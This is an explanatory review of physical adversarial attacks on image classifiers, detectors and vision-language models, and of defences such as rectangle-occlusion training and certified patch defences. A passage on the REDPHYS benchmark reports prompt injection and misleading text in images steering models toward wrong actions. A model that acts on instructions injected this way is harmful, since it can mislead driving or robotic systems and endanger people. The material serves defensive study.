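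An attacker can also alter the camera instead of the scene. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, put a mostly transparent sticker with small dots over a lens. Each dot adds the same faint blur to everything the camera sees. Across five pairs of objects, such as a keyboard to be mistaken for a computer mouse, the classifier gave about half of the images the intended wrong label, and its accuracy fell to 27%. The dots are hard to notice, but they are not small in l∞. In the paper's illustration, a dot replaces up to 30% of the colour at its centre, which can shift a pixel by 76 levels.

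Sensor attacks exploit the way a device measures the world. Sharif and colleagues describe glasses that Yamada and others built with near-infrared lamps. Camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, and the lamps added enough noise to the picture to prevent face detection, though the glasses were conspicuous. Self-driving cars may also use LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. Eight of the 11 LiDAR attacks in Wei and colleagues' table use lasers. LiDAR outputs a set of points in space, so a norm ball defined on pixels doesn't apply to it.

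Attackers can also use written text against vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in words. Such a model can read an instruction in a picture and act on it. In *REDPHYS*, a benchmark of tasks such as driving and grasping, Lou, Zheng and Zhao (2026) attached an extra image containing misleading text. The models' average error rate was 49.4%, compared with 32.9% without an attack.

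### What a defender can bound

To turn one of these classes into a perturbation set, a defender has to limit some property of the change to the image, such as its area, contrast (how far the pixel values move), location or duration. The table gives a rough judgement of which limits are realistic, based on how the attacks work.

| What the attacker alters | Area | Contrast | Location | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
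| Added object | Yes, if it has to stay small | No | Sometimes: glasses sit on the face, but a patch can lie anywhere | No |
| Whole surface | Only by the object's size | No | Yes, the object itself | No |
| Pose or viewpoint | No | No | No | Only while the camera or object moves |
| Light or shadow | Partly | Yes, by the power of the lamp; a shadow can only darken | Partly | Sometimes |
| Lens | Partly | Yes, if the dots have to stay faint | No | No |
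| Sensor | Rarely | Partly, by the power of the source | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Written text | Yes, but a few words may be enough | No | No | No |

An l0 bound limits only the area of a change, which suits added objects, and an l∞ bound limits only its contrast, which suits faint dots on a lens. A defender would limit changes in pose by angle, which none of the four columns covers. Text is even harder to bound because its effect depends on what the words mean, so an area limit that stops a patch may still leave ample space for a sentence.

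Any such limit is justified only if something stops the attacker from exceeding it. The researcher whose glasses failed when they covered 6% of the image switched to a pair that covered 10%. A defender who had set the limit at 6% to match the first pair would have had no guarantee against the second. A guard at a staffed entrance enforces a limit by turning away people with covered faces, but nobody does this for a camera on an empty road.

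### Three ways in which a list can fall short

"Hard to enumerate" can mean several things, so a definition helps. Let T be the set of attack types that an attacker might use, and let Θₜ be the possible settings of type t, such as the position and colours of a sticker. Write Aₜ(x, θ) for the image that results when the attacker applies type t with settings θ to the scene x. The perturbation set of x is then

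S(x) = { Aₜ(x, θ) : t ∈ T, θ ∈ Θₜ }

A defender has enumerated this set if they can name every type in T and, for each type, can either cover all its settings or reliably find the worst one. A set is hard to enumerate if the defender can't do this. They may fail because a known type has too many settings, because attackers combine known types, or because T contains types nobody has thought of.

The number of settings is often enormous. Li and colleagues allow up to ten dots, each in one of ten colours. On an image of 224 × 224 pixels, one dot can appear in about 500,000 ways and ten dots in more than 10⁵⁰. No defender can try them all, but no defender can try every image in a norm ball either. In an l∞ ball of 8 levels around a CIFAR-10 image, each of the 3,072 values can take up to 17 levels, which gives about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images. Adversarial training is still feasible because it follows gradients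 to a bad case instead of checking every one. The dot model is also differentiable, so the same kind of search works on it. A proof can also cover a whole family of settings at once, as *PatchCleanser* (2021) does for patches on any image classifier. Researchers therefore already have methods for dealing with a large number of settings, provided that someone has described the type of attack precisely.

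Combinations are harder because robustness to each type of attack separately doesn't imply robustness to several together. Suppose a classifier recognises a stop sign as long as its score stays above 0, and an unaltered sign scores 1. A sticker that lowers the score by 0.7 doesn't fool it, and neither does a shadow that lowers the score by 0.6. If their effects add, the two together lower the score to −0.3, and the classifier no longer recognises the sign. The graffiti stickers that worked from 30 degrees but failed from straight ahead show a real interaction between a sticker and a viewpoint.

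The seven classes in the table allow 120 combinations of two or more, before counting the settings within each class. If a sticker and a shadow each have 1,000 settings, the pair has a million. A defender can train and test on combinations, but has to decide which ones are likely and how strong each part may be. A proof of robustness to any small patch no longer applies once a shadow falls across the rest of the sign, because the proof assumes that the pixels outside the patch are unchanged. Adding a second sensor may be a cheaper defense if the same combination is unlikely to fool both.

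When an attack type is missing from T, neither a better search nor a longer proof helps, because both start from a description of the attack. The history of the field suggests that types are regularly missing. Wei and colleagues' table of attacks on traffic-sign recognition lists only patches up to 2020, then the first light attack in 2021, a shadow attack in 2022, and more light attacks in 2023 and 2024. Li and colleagues presented their lens sticker in 2019 as the first attack to interfere with the optical path between object and camera. A defender who followed the literature closely in 2018 and trained on glasses, stickers and patches would have had no examples of dots on a lens in the training data.

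The model might have resisted the dots anyway. The only way to find out whether a model resists attack types it wasn't trained on is to leave some types out of training and test on them, and even that is indirect evidence about types that don't exist yet. An operator can also take precautions that work without robustness to the new type, such as comparing what the camera detects with a map, or collecting failures and retraining after the first incident, though retraining helps less if that incident is a crash.

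The number of unknown attack types also depends on how broadly the defender describes the known ones. Hats and makeup followed eyeglasses as attacks on face recognition, but all three give the attacker control over part of the face. A defence against arbitrary content in any region of a given size covers them without naming them. Wei and colleagues even class the shadow attack as a kind of patch, though they class projected patterns as light attacks. Broad descriptions therefore make a list shorter and less likely to need new entries. But the defender must then withstand many changes that no attacker can produce, such as the scattered pixel changes in an l0 ball.

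### Tests on commercial cars

These attacks matter only if they work on systems that people use, but most of the demonstrations above targeted models that the researchers had built or could inspect. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested attacks from the literature on four recent car models from leading US brands.

The researchers chose three published methods for hiding a sign from a detector, including that of Eykholt and colleagues. All three had worked on models other than the one used to design them. Since the cars' software is closed, they computed each attack on two public detectors and hoped it would also work on the cars. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, which makes five pairs of car and sign. With three methods and two detectors, this gave 30 test set-ups. They ran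 each set-up three times, at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure in sunny weather.

In 28 of the 30 set-ups, the attack failed every time. In the other two, which used the same car, it hid a stop sign in all three runs. The success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred from one model to another. The method with the highest published rate, 89.8%, fooled none of the cars, while the method of Eykholt and colleagues, with a published rate of 18.9%, produced one of the two successes.

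Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory explains much of the gap. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. If a car stores every sign it detects until it has driven past, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed throughout the approach. An attacker who wants to create a false sign has to succeed only once. Let fⱼ be the success rate in the j-th stretch of road long enough for the car to store a sign. Then

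P(sign stays hidden) = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

With five stretches and a success rate of 50% in each, the sign stays hidden throughout 3% of the time, while a false sign appears at least once 97% of the time. Published success rates usually average over the stretches and so miss this difference. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of the three hiding attacks on models that the attacker knew fully, the averages of 57%, 87% and 48% fell to 7%, 45% and 5%. The formula assumes that success in each stretch is independent of success in the others. If the light favours the attacker for the whole drive, the true figures will be higher.

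Memory explains the car results poorly, though it is a good reason to distrust averages. The car that the attacks fooled has this memory, and the only car without it resisted every attack. Against the fooled car, the method of Eykholt and colleagues succeeded when the pattern was computed on one public detector and failed when it was computed on the other. The car's memory was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how well the pattern transferred to the unknown model. *FACESEC*, a framework for testing face recognition, gives related evidence that an attacker without access to the model gains much more from knowing its architecture than from knowing its training data. The car makers keep both the architecture and the training data secret.

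The low driving speed also made it harder to hide signs from the cars, if the formula is right. A car takes about 22 seconds to reach a sign 50 metres away at 5 mph, and about 4 seconds at 30 mph. If a car needs one second to store a sign, an attack that works 90% of the time in each second hides the sign on 10% of slow approaches but on 66% of fast ones. The researchers did not test false signs on the cars, although these attacks are easier according to their formula. On six public models not used to design the attacks, they estimated a 64% success rate for one paper's method of creating false signs and 12% for its method of hiding real ones.

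*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that its altered speed-limit signs consistently deceived a commercial perception system in real driving, even though the attackers had no access to the system's internals. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the traffic-sign systems sold in the US in 2023. This estimate looks too high, because they tested one model from each of four brands but counted all the sales of five brands.

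Based on the tests, an attacker who prints a published pattern and puts it on a random stop sign will probably achieve nothing. But an attacker who can try several patterns on the same model of car may find one that works every time, which would expose every car with the same software. Defenders therefore can't rely on a low average success rate when attackers can choose the pattern that works.

### Injected text in *REDPHYS*

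In *REDPHYS*, Lou and colleagues compare a wider range of attacks, running 12 methods on 13 vision-language models. They used 832 test cases from fields such as driving, robotic manipulation and physical reasoning. The attacker prepared each case in advance, without accessing or querying the model. The scores count every wrong answer, so they need to be compared with the 32.9% error rate without any attack.

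| Attack | Average error rate | Increase over no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions added to the text prompt | 64.8% | 31.9 points |
| Best attack with l∞-bounded noise (16 levels) | 54.6% | 21.7 points |
| Misleading text in an extra image | 49.4% | 16.5 points |
| Simple blend with a picture of the intended error | 44.8% | 11.9 points |
| Noise confined to plausible regions of the scene | 33.0% | 0.1 points |

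Injected instructions were the most successful method on 12 of the 13 models, and model size made little difference to their success. In one model family, the error rate under injection was 63.7% for the smallest version and 64.3% for one more than ten times as large. The researchers had switched off the models' explicit reasoning, which may have made the models easier to mislead.

The "physical" in the benchmark's name refers to the tasks more than to the attacks. The winning method added text to the prompt, which someone holding a sign beside the road can't do. Putting the text in an extra image is closer to a physical attack, but that image is still separate from the scene. These results show that models act on instructions that contradict the scene, but not how often a painted sentence would work at a distance, from an angle or in poor light.

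The weak result for local noise has limits too, because the attacker had to design the noise without seeing the model, and Brown and colleagues' patch was also much less effective under those conditions. But the comparison is evidence against dismissing norm-bounded noise as irrelevant, since within 16 levels that noise raised the error rate far more than the physically plausible attack did. An attacker needs access to the image file to add this noise, because 16 levels is less than the average error from printing and scanning.

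Lou and colleagues also tried three defences that process the input before the model receives it. One, which rewrites the prompt and cleans the image, reduced the error rate under prompt injection from 65.6% to 43.9%. The other two, a patch remover and a frequency filter, left that rate at about 65%, though the filter reduced the error rate under one type of l∞ noise from 48.1% to 42.4%. None of the three helped against misleading text in an extra image, and the prompt-rewriting defence slightly raised the error rate there, from 49.1% to 50.8%. A defender might have listed prompt injection and misleading text in an image as one type of attack, because both use words to mislead the model.

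## Training against an adversarial rectangle instead of a norm ball

A defender who cannot list every physical attack can look for a feature that many of them share. Adversarial eyeglasses and stickers on a stop sign look nothing alike, but both cover part of the image with content the attacker has designed. Wu and colleagues used this shared feature to explore whether one defence could work against a broad range of physical attacks. They trained classifiers against a single abstract attack, in which the attacker places a small rectangle anywhere in the image and fills it with an adversarial pattern.

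The idea assumes that attacks work by covering something, that attackers keep the covered area small to avoid suspicion, and that a model trained to cope with rectangles can also cope with other shapes. Stickers on a stop sign avoid suspicion because they pass for vandalism, whereas Wu and colleagues judge that a poster over the entire sign would look highly suspicious. Attacks that use viewpoint or coloured light cover nothing, so the idea does not extend to them.

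### Norm-based defences against glasses, stickers and patches

Before proposing a new defence, Wu and colleagues measured how well existing defences handled physically realizable attacks. One of their networks recognised ten celebrities in 224 × 224 pixel images and labelled 98.94% of 470 test photographs correctly. Another, much smaller network recognised 16 types of US road sign in 32 × 32 pixel images. It labelled 98.69% of 1,148 validation images correctly, including all 40 stop signs targeted by the sticker attack.

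The defences were l∞ adversarial training and randomized smoothing. Some versions of the training used a fixed bound of 4 or 8 levels out of 255. Others used curriculum adversarial training, which started at 4 levels and doubled the bound in stages up to 32. The smoothed classifiers used 1,000 noisy copies of each image. The attacker always had full access to the model.

On 40 stop signs, 1,000 steps of the sticker attack reduced the undefended network's accuracy from 100% to 25% (10 signs). The best l∞-trained network kept 42.5% (17 signs) and the best smoothed one 62.5% (25 signs). These figures are rough because the sample is small, and the 95% confidence intervals for the undefended network (about 14% to 40%) and the l∞-trained one (about 29% to 58%) overlap.

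The same defences did worse on faces, where the attacker's eyeglass frames covered 6.5% of the image. The most robust l∞-trained networks were less than 70% accurate without an attack and less than 40% accurate under strong attacks. Training in stages preserved more accuracy on unattacked images but gave much less robustness. With smoothing, accuracy was below 20% against relatively weak attacks and often close to zero against strong ones.

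For the adversarial patch, the attacker designed one pattern on a few images and then pasted it at random positions onto new ones. A patch covering 5% of a face lowered accuracy to 80.69% for the undefended network and to 48.26% for the network trained in stages up to 16 levels, so the defence made the attack more effective. All eight versions of l∞ training scored below the undefended network at this patch size, with accuracies from 21.80% to 57.38%, so an unlucky choice of settings does not explain the result. They all scored higher only when the patch covered at least 20% of the face, and by then the undefended network was below 10%. Wu and colleagues offer no explanation, but perhaps a network that learns to ignore faint patterns comes to rely more on bold ones, which a patch can supply.

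On road signs, however, l∞ training raised accuracy from 75.87% to 86.93% against a patch covering 5% of the image. Smoothing also helped somewhat on faces, where one version kept 58.83% accuracy under a 10% patch, compared with 41.21% for the undefended network. Norm-bounded robustness carried over to physical attacks partly on signs and very unreliably on faces, so these experiments don't support the claim that it never carries over.

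### Whether the norm-based training had worked

The poor results have two possible explanations. Norm-bounded attacks might be so hard to train against that the networks learned little robustness of any kind. Or the networks may have learned norm-bounded robustness as intended but needed a different kind.

To decide between these, Wu and colleagues attacked the same kinds of model with norm-bounded noise. Under 20 steps of PGD with an l∞ bound of 8 levels, the undefended face network fell to 0% accuracy, while the one trained in stages up to 16 levels was 73.62% accurate. On signs, the figures were 24.65% and 86.76%. Against l2 noise of size 3, smoothing raised accuracy on faces from 3.19% to 82.98%, but its best result on signs was only 26.22%.

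The training had therefore made the networks more robust to the kind of noise it used, and the mismatch between noise and stickers better explains their poor results against stickers. A search longer than 20 steps would probably have lowered the defended networks' scores. At a bound of 16 levels, going from 7 to 20 steps reduced one face network's score from 45.74% to 35.96%. But the gaps at 8 levels exceed 60 percentage points, so a somewhat stronger attack would be unlikely to change the conclusion.

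### The rectangular occlusion attack

Wu and colleagues kept the robust training objective but replaced the norm ball in it with the set of images that contain one adversarial rectangle. The attacker then solves

max over M ∈ R and δ of L(θ, x + M · δ, y)

Here M is a mask with the value 1 inside a rectangle of fixed size and 0 elsewhere, R is the set of these masks for all positions, and δ is the change to the pixels. The rectangle covered about 10% of a face image (100 × 50 or 70 × 70 pixels) and about 5% of a sign image (10 × 5 or 7 × 7 pixels). Any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker, so the defender doesn't need to guess which one a real attacker would want.

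The most direct method is to run PGD inside the rectangle at every position and keep the worst result, but this takes too long. Moving a 70 × 70 square across a face in steps of 5 pixels gives 961 positions, and 50 PGD steps at each would require about 48,000 gradient computations for a single training image. The faster method separates the search for a position from the search for a pattern:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the unaltered image.
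2. For each position on the grid, add up the squared gradient values inside the rectangle. A high sum indicates a region where small changes affect the loss strongly.
3. Keep the positions with the highest sums, 30 for a face and 10 for a sign.
4. Place a plain grey rectangle at each of these positions and choose the position where it raises the loss most.
5. Run PGD inside the rectangle at that position and leave all other pixels unchanged.
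6. Update the network's parameters to reduce the loss on the resulting image.

A slower version skips the first three steps and tries the grey rectangle at every position on the grid. Both versions run PGD at only one position per image. This saves computation, but the search can miss the worst place for an adversarial pattern if a grey rectangle does little harm there. Wu and colleagues call training on these images Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA).

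### Accuracy after rectangle training

After 1,000 steps of the sticker attack, the best rectangle-trained network still recognised 90.5% of the stop signs, compared with 62.5% for the best smoothed network. The 16 rectangle-trained versions differed in the shape of the rectangle, the search method and the number of PGD steps. Their median score was 81.5% and the worst was 71%. Choosing the best version by its score on the same 40 signs makes the 90.5% somewhat optimistic, but even the worst version did better than the best smoothed network.

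Rectangle training was also far more effective than the norm-based defences against adversarial glasses. *FACESEC*, whose authors include Tong and Vorobeychik from the original team, reports an 80% improvement in robustness. The rectangle's proportions made little difference on faces if training used enough PGD steps.

The next table shows accuracy under the adversarial patch, by the share of the image the patch covers. The l∞ rows are for networks trained in stages up to 16 levels. Rectangle training used rectangles covering 10% of a face or 5% of a sign.

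| Task and defence | No patch | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, undefended | 99.30% | 80.69% | 41.21% | 19.41% | 9.76% | 5.75% |
| Faces, l∞ training | 94.15% | 48.26% | 34.38% | 28.85% | 23.54% | 19.02% |
| Faces, smoothing (σ = 1) | 98.83% | 61.99% | 36.26% | 33.80% | 24.68% | 16.02% |
| Faces, rectangle training (100 × 50) | 99.30% | 98.72% | 97.83% | 97.18% | 81.24% | 24.19% |
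| Signs, undefended | 98.38% | 75.87% | 58.62% | 40.68% | 33.10% | 22.47% |
| Signs, l∞ training | 96.77% | 86.93% | 70.21% | 66.11% | 51.13% | 40.77% |
| Signs, smoothing (σ = 0.5) | 95.39% | 83.28% | 68.17% | 53.86% | 48.79% | 33.10% |
| Signs, rectangle training (7 × 7) | 94.69% | 90.68% | 88.41% | 81.79% | 72.30% | 58.71% |

On faces, the defended network kept 97.18% accuracy when the patch was 1.5 times as large as the training rectangle, but only 24.19% when it was 2.5 times as large. Accuracy declined more gradually on signs. When stickers covered 5% of a sign, rectangle training was less than 4 points better than l∞ training, so a defender who expected only very small stickers would have gained little by switching.

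The high scores on faces partly reflect an easy test. The attacker designed one patch for many images and target positions, but an attacker who can tailor the patch to a single photograph is much stronger. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, tested both kinds of attacker on a similar defence for CIFAR-10. Their most robust model kept about 91% accuracy under a patch that had to work on many images, but only 55% when the attacker could optimise the patch's content and position for each image. In Wu and colleagues' three main tests, the attacker could not optimise the position, because the glasses and stickers had fixed masks and the patch was placed at random.

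The tests also involved only ten people and forty stop signs, and every attack was a simulation.

### The cost on unaltered images

Rectangle training hardly changed accuracy on unaltered faces but lowered it on signs. The network that recognised 90.5% of the attacked stop signs labelled 92.51% of the full validation set correctly, compared with 98.69% for the undefended network. A version that used the faster position search reached 95.82% but recognised only 84% of the attacked stop signs. The defence still recognised every unaltered stop sign, so the extra errors were on other signs.

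Part of the drop in accuracy probably comes from rectangles that hide what is needed to identify the image. A 7 × 7 square on a small picture of a speed-limit sign can cover most of a digit, and in one of the paper's illustrations it makes the network classify a 45 mph sign as 30 mph. On faces, the search tended to cover the eyes and upper lip, which Wu and colleagues admit makes people harder for humans to recognise too. Like a large norm ball, the set of rectangles can therefore include pictures in which the right answer is no longer visible.

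Rao and colleagues avoided this loss of accuracy by keeping patches out of the central 10 × 10 pixels of each image. They also used unaltered images for half of every training batch. On CIFAR-10, their most robust model made errors on 8.8% of unaltered images, slightly fewer than the 9.7% of an ordinary model. On a set of German traffic signs, the error rate stayed at 2.7%. Training on patches therefore doesn't have to reduce ordinary accuracy. But a vandal can put a sticker in the middle of a sign, and their threat model excludes that case.

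### Other shapes, positions and patterns

A model that resisted every adversarial rectangle of a given size would also resist any shape that fits inside one, because the attacker can leave the rest of the rectangle unchanged. Testing whether shape matters therefore requires patterns that do not fit. The stop-sign attack meets this requirement because its mask consists of several small rectangles, whereas training used a single rectangle.

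Wu and colleagues added three masks of their own: a combination of triangles and a circle, one large triangle, and a heart. Rectangle training remained effective against all three, on both faces and signs. The heart covered 8% of the face, less than the training rectangle, but it would not quite have fitted inside the rectangle because a heart fills only about two thirds of the box around it. The experiment supports the claim that a mask's outline matters little when its area is similar to the rectangle's, but it doesn't show that the defence works against larger shapes.

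Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *RADAP*, train face recognition with irregular blobs instead of rectangles, because real patches have diverse shapes and they consider rectangular masks too uniform. *STROKE* (2026) describes an attack with "sparse structural occlusions" and tests it on models with various defences, including some designed for patches. The patch defences lowered the attack's success rate and made it need many more queries, but the occlusions still changed some predictions. This is a reason for caution about defences that expect one compact patch, though rectangle training is not among the patch defences the paper names.

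Position has a clearer effect. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) examines a patch worn on the forehead and also tests it physically on ten people. Removing the patch's lower edge, near the eyebrows, almost eliminated its effect, while trimming the top made little difference. An attacker who finds the right strip of the face can therefore use a much smaller patch, which is a good reason to search for the worst position during training.

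A plain rectangle of noise on the forehead had a minimal effect on the network for which the researchers had designed the patch, so the attack depends on the patch's pattern. Training on meaningless occlusions also gives little protection. When Rao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on patches with random contents, its accuracy under a strong patch attack was 0.1%. Models trained on adversarial rectangles must therefore learn to avoid being misled by the rectangle's contents, as well as to cope with missing parts of an image.

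### Whether attackers have to stay small

Limiting a patch's area weakens attackers who respect the limit. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) studies systems that search a collection of pictures for the same person. The systems are scored by mean average precision, which is high when the right person's pictures come at the top of the results. An adversarial patch reduced this score from 90% to less than 1%, while a patch three times smaller reduced it only to 60%.

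The weak point of rectangle training is its assumption that an attack must cover a small area to avoid suspicion. A person can cover half of their face without looking suspicious if everyone else does so too, as with face masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. *FACESEC* tests rectangle training against this case, using a coloured grid designed for a cloth mask. The grid has only 16 × 8 cells because coarse fabric cannot carry fine patterns. *FACESEC* also tests adversarial glasses and a set of stickers on the cheeks and forehead that covered about 20% of the image.

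For this test they retrained five face-recognition networks with DOA on 100 people instead of ten, and attacked one photograph of each person. The attacker knew the networks and aimed to get any wrong identity. Mask attacks still succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five. One of those four was based on VGGFace, the architecture that Wu and colleagues had used, and it kept more than 70% accuracy against the glasses and the stickers.

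Area alone does not explain these results. On the remaining network, FaceNet, rectangle training reduced the success rate of mask attacks from 100% to 24% but was considerably less effective against glasses and stickers. If masks were difficult only because they are too large, FaceNet should have shown the opposite pattern. *FACESEC* concludes that the defence's effectiveness depends heavily on both the attack and the network architecture. This is a more serious limitation than a maximum patch size, because a defender could check the size of the patches they expect but would have to test every architecture separately.

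The original test on ten people and the test on 100 both used networks that choose a name from a fixed list. Liu and colleagues point out that real systems often also have to handle unknown people, while many patch defences, including DOA, focus mainly on image classification. In *FACESEC*, undefended systems that handle unknown people were generally more vulnerable than fixed-list ones. The success on ten celebrities is therefore weak evidence of how well rectangle training would work in systems that handle unknown people.

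People can wear patterned clothing, as they can face masks, without attracting attention. Clothing can cover most of a body, a far larger area than any rectangle in these experiments. Whether a guard would tolerate a mask or a piece of clothing is therefore a poor guide to how many pixels the attacker controls.

### Weakness against small noise

If norm-based training often fails against stickers, rectangle training might be expected to fail against noise. Wu and colleagues tested this in an appendix. Under l∞ noise of 4 levels, which most people would hardly notice, their best-known face model (the one with the 100 × 50 rectangle and the slower search) scored 1.06%, compared with 1.70% for the undefended network. Four versions of the defence scored between 0.43% and 3.40% against the same noise, and all four did worse than the undefended network against noise of 2 levels.

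| l∞ bound | Faces, undefended | Faces, four rectangle-trained versions | Signs, undefended | Signs, four rectangle-trained versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 44.04% | 33.40% to 40.64% | 89.54% | 89.54% to 91.81% |
| 4 levels | 1.70% | 0.43% to 3.40% | 61.58% | 76.57% to 79.52% |
| 8 levels | 0% | 0% | 24.65% | 39.02% to 46.86% |
| 16 levels | 0% | 0% | 5.14% | 5.83% to 7.84% |

On signs, the defence raised accuracy against such noise by 14 to 22 points at bounds of 4 and 8 levels. Wu and colleagues describe it as largely unhelpful against this noise, but that is true only of faces. Training against l∞ noise also gave the sign classifier some protection against patches. On faces, neither kind of training reliably helped against the other attack. The two tasks differ in network, image size and classes, and the experiments don't show which difference is responsible. The sign results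 do rule out a general rule that robustness to patches and robustness to noise are unrelated.

The failure on faces is acceptable if the attacker can't change every pixel. Wu and colleagues place l∞ attacks outside their threat model because the defence assumes that the attacker modifies only a small share of the scene. That assumption is reasonable for an attacker with a printed sticker, but it fails when the same classifier also accepts uploaded images. The defence also offers no protection against a film over the lens that changes all pixels slightly.

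Combining the two kinds of protection is difficult. In *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, Shua, David and Sharif (2024) consider both an attacker who adds l∞ noise and one who places patches covering about 5% of the pixels. They defend against one at a time, and write that they know of no defence that covers both. They propose changing the road signs themselves. A search program alters the symbols and colours so that a network can tell the signs apart more easily under attack, and the network is then trained on the new designs. This raised robust accuracy by up to 25.18% compared with leading existing methods, and also raised accuracy on unaltered images. The method requires the defender to be able to redesign the objects being recognised, as a road authority can with its signs, so it can't be used for faces.

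### Stronger searches for the worst patch

Rectangle training has an advantage over defences that filter out patches before classification, because an attacker who knows how a filter works can often design a patch that gets past it. Liu and colleagues name several early filters with this weakness and note that DOA does not share it. The trained network is the whole defence, so an attacker can run an ordinary gradient attack on it directly, as in the tests with glasses and stickers.

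A direct attack may still overstate robustness if it stops too early. In the stop-sign test, going from 10 to 1,000 steps lowered the best rectangle-trained network's accuracy only from 92% to 90.5%, which suggests that more steps would have changed little. Rao and colleagues found a much larger drop on CIFAR-10. They trained one model on adversarial patches of 8 × 8 pixels at random positions, then attacked it with patches at random positions and three restarts. Its accuracy was 82% after 100 attack steps, 62% after 500 and 43% after 1,000, so a test that stopped at 100 steps would have reported nearly twice the accuracy found at 1,000.

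The patterns may differ because the stop-sign attacker had fixed stickers and started from a single random pattern, while the patch attacker could try several positions. The image sets also differ, and Rao and colleagues got much better results on traffic signs than on CIFAR-10. On the German signs, their models trained on patches in optimised positions kept about 89% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 1% for an ordinary model. This independent result supports the original finding that training on adversarial patches works well for signs.

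It is less clear whether training has to search for the worst position. Rao and colleagues moved each patch during the attack in whichever direction raised the loss most, which required up to five times as many passes through the network. On CIFAR-10, a model trained on randomly placed patches with 50 steps of pattern search reached 64% accuracy under the strongest attack, while a model trained with the full position search and 25 steps reached 55%. On the German signs, a position search that needed less computation gave 90% accuracy, compared with 80% for random placement with the same amount of computation. Evidently, searching for the worst position can be wasted effort if training uses too few steps to optimize the pattern inside the patch.

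Others have since used adversarial rectangles or patches in different settings. Shao, Perera and colleagues (2022), in *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning*, used the rectangular occlusion attack to test classifiers that must also recognise when an object belongs to none of the known classes. *IPG* (2025) applies patch-based adversarial training to object detectors and then generates new patches against the trained detector. The new patches are necessary because patches designed for the original detector may fail against the trained one even if it is not robust.

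All these scores are upper bounds on robustness. Wu and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether anyone could certify a model against rectangular occlusions, and whether certified models would work as well in practice as their own.

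## Guarantees against any patch up to a given size

A model trained on adversarial rectangles is only known to withstand the patches that someone has tried. Showing that no other patch can fool it takes a proof, because there are too many to test. A square patch 32 pixels wide covers about 2% of a 224 × 224 image, but it can lie in 37,249 positions, with about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible contents in each.

A defence can work whatever the patch contains by blacking out the region around it. The classifier then receives the same image it would have received if that region had been blacked out and there had been no patch. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, but a few dozen overlapping masks are enough to ensure that at least one covers it completely. Deciding which masked image to trust is difficult because the attacker may control the classifier's answer on every image in which part of the patch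 is still visible.

Such a proof, like a smoothing certificate, holds against adaptive attackers. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that these attackers could substantially bypass the uncertified defences it tested.

### Small receptive fields

*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) limits how far a patch's influence can spread inside an image classifier. Each of the classifier's internal features depends on a region of the picture called its receptive field. In ResNet-50, a standard network, this region is 483 pixels wide, so even a small patch can affect most features. In the paper's test, a patch covering 3% of the image made ResNet-50 misclassify 99.9% of the ImageNet pictures.

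PatchGuard uses a network whose features each depend on a small square of the image, for example 17 pixels wide. Each square contributes evidence for every class, and the network normally adds up this evidence. If the squares start 8 pixels apart, a 32-pixel patch can affect at most (32 + 17 − 1)/8 = 6 of them in each direction, or 36 out of several hundred. To change the total with so few squares, the patch has to produce unusually strong evidence for a wrong class.

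For each class, the defence therefore finds the 6 × 6 window with the most evidence, deletes it and adds up the rest. This removes strong false evidence, and any false evidence too weak to be deleted adds no more than the genuine evidence deleted in its place. A wrong class therefore ends up with no more evidence than it had outside the patch. The correct class can lose the evidence under the patch and in one further window. If it still wins for every possible patch position, the defence certifies the image.

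On ImageNet, PatchGuard certified 26.0% of test images against a patch covering 2% of the image. It classified 54.6% of unaltered images correctly, while undefended classifiers already reached 80% to 90%. A network that uses only small fragments of an image has trouble recognising many objects, which also limits its certified accuracy.

### Double masking

PatchCleanser masks the pixels instead of the features, so it works with any classifier. It needs a set of masks such that every allowed patch lies completely under at least one of them. Given an image, it proceeds as follows:

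1. Apply each mask on its own and classify the result.
2. If all the labels agree, return that label.
3. Otherwise, find the most common label. For each mask that produced a different label, keep that mask in place and add every mask in the set as a second one. If all the resulting labels match the label from the first mask alone, return it.
4. If no label passes this test, return the most common label from the first round.

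Suppose a patch on a stop sign makes the classifier output "speed limit" under most masks. One mask hides the whole patch and gives "stop", and another hides half of it and gives "yield". The defence tests both answers by adding second masks. When the patch is half hidden, one of the second masks covers it fully and changes the answer to "stop", so the defence rejects "yield". When the first mask already hides the whole patch, a second mask only covers more of an ordinary stop sign, so the answer stays "stop" and the defence returns it.

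The guarantee depends on how the classifier handles the unpatched image. Let x be that image, y its correct label, F the classifier and M the set of masks, and write x ⊙ m for the image with mask m applied. The condition is

F(x ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = y for all m₀ and m₁ in M

This includes pairing a mask with itself, which amounts to a single mask. If the condition holds, the defence returns y for every patched version x′ of the image. The proof uses the fact that x′ ⊙ m = x ⊙ m whenever m covers the patch, and goes through the three ways in which the defence can return a label:

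- **All the first-round labels agree.** One of the masks covers the patch, so its label is y. The agreed label is therefore y.
- **A label passes the second-round test.** One of the second masks covers the patch and gives y. A wrong label would have met this disagreement and failed the test, so any label that passes is y.
- **No label passes, and the defence returns the most common one.** Suppose this label were wrong. The mask that covers the patch gives y, so the defence would have tested it in the second round. Every second mask would also have given y, and the defence would have returned y at that point. The most common label must therefore be y.

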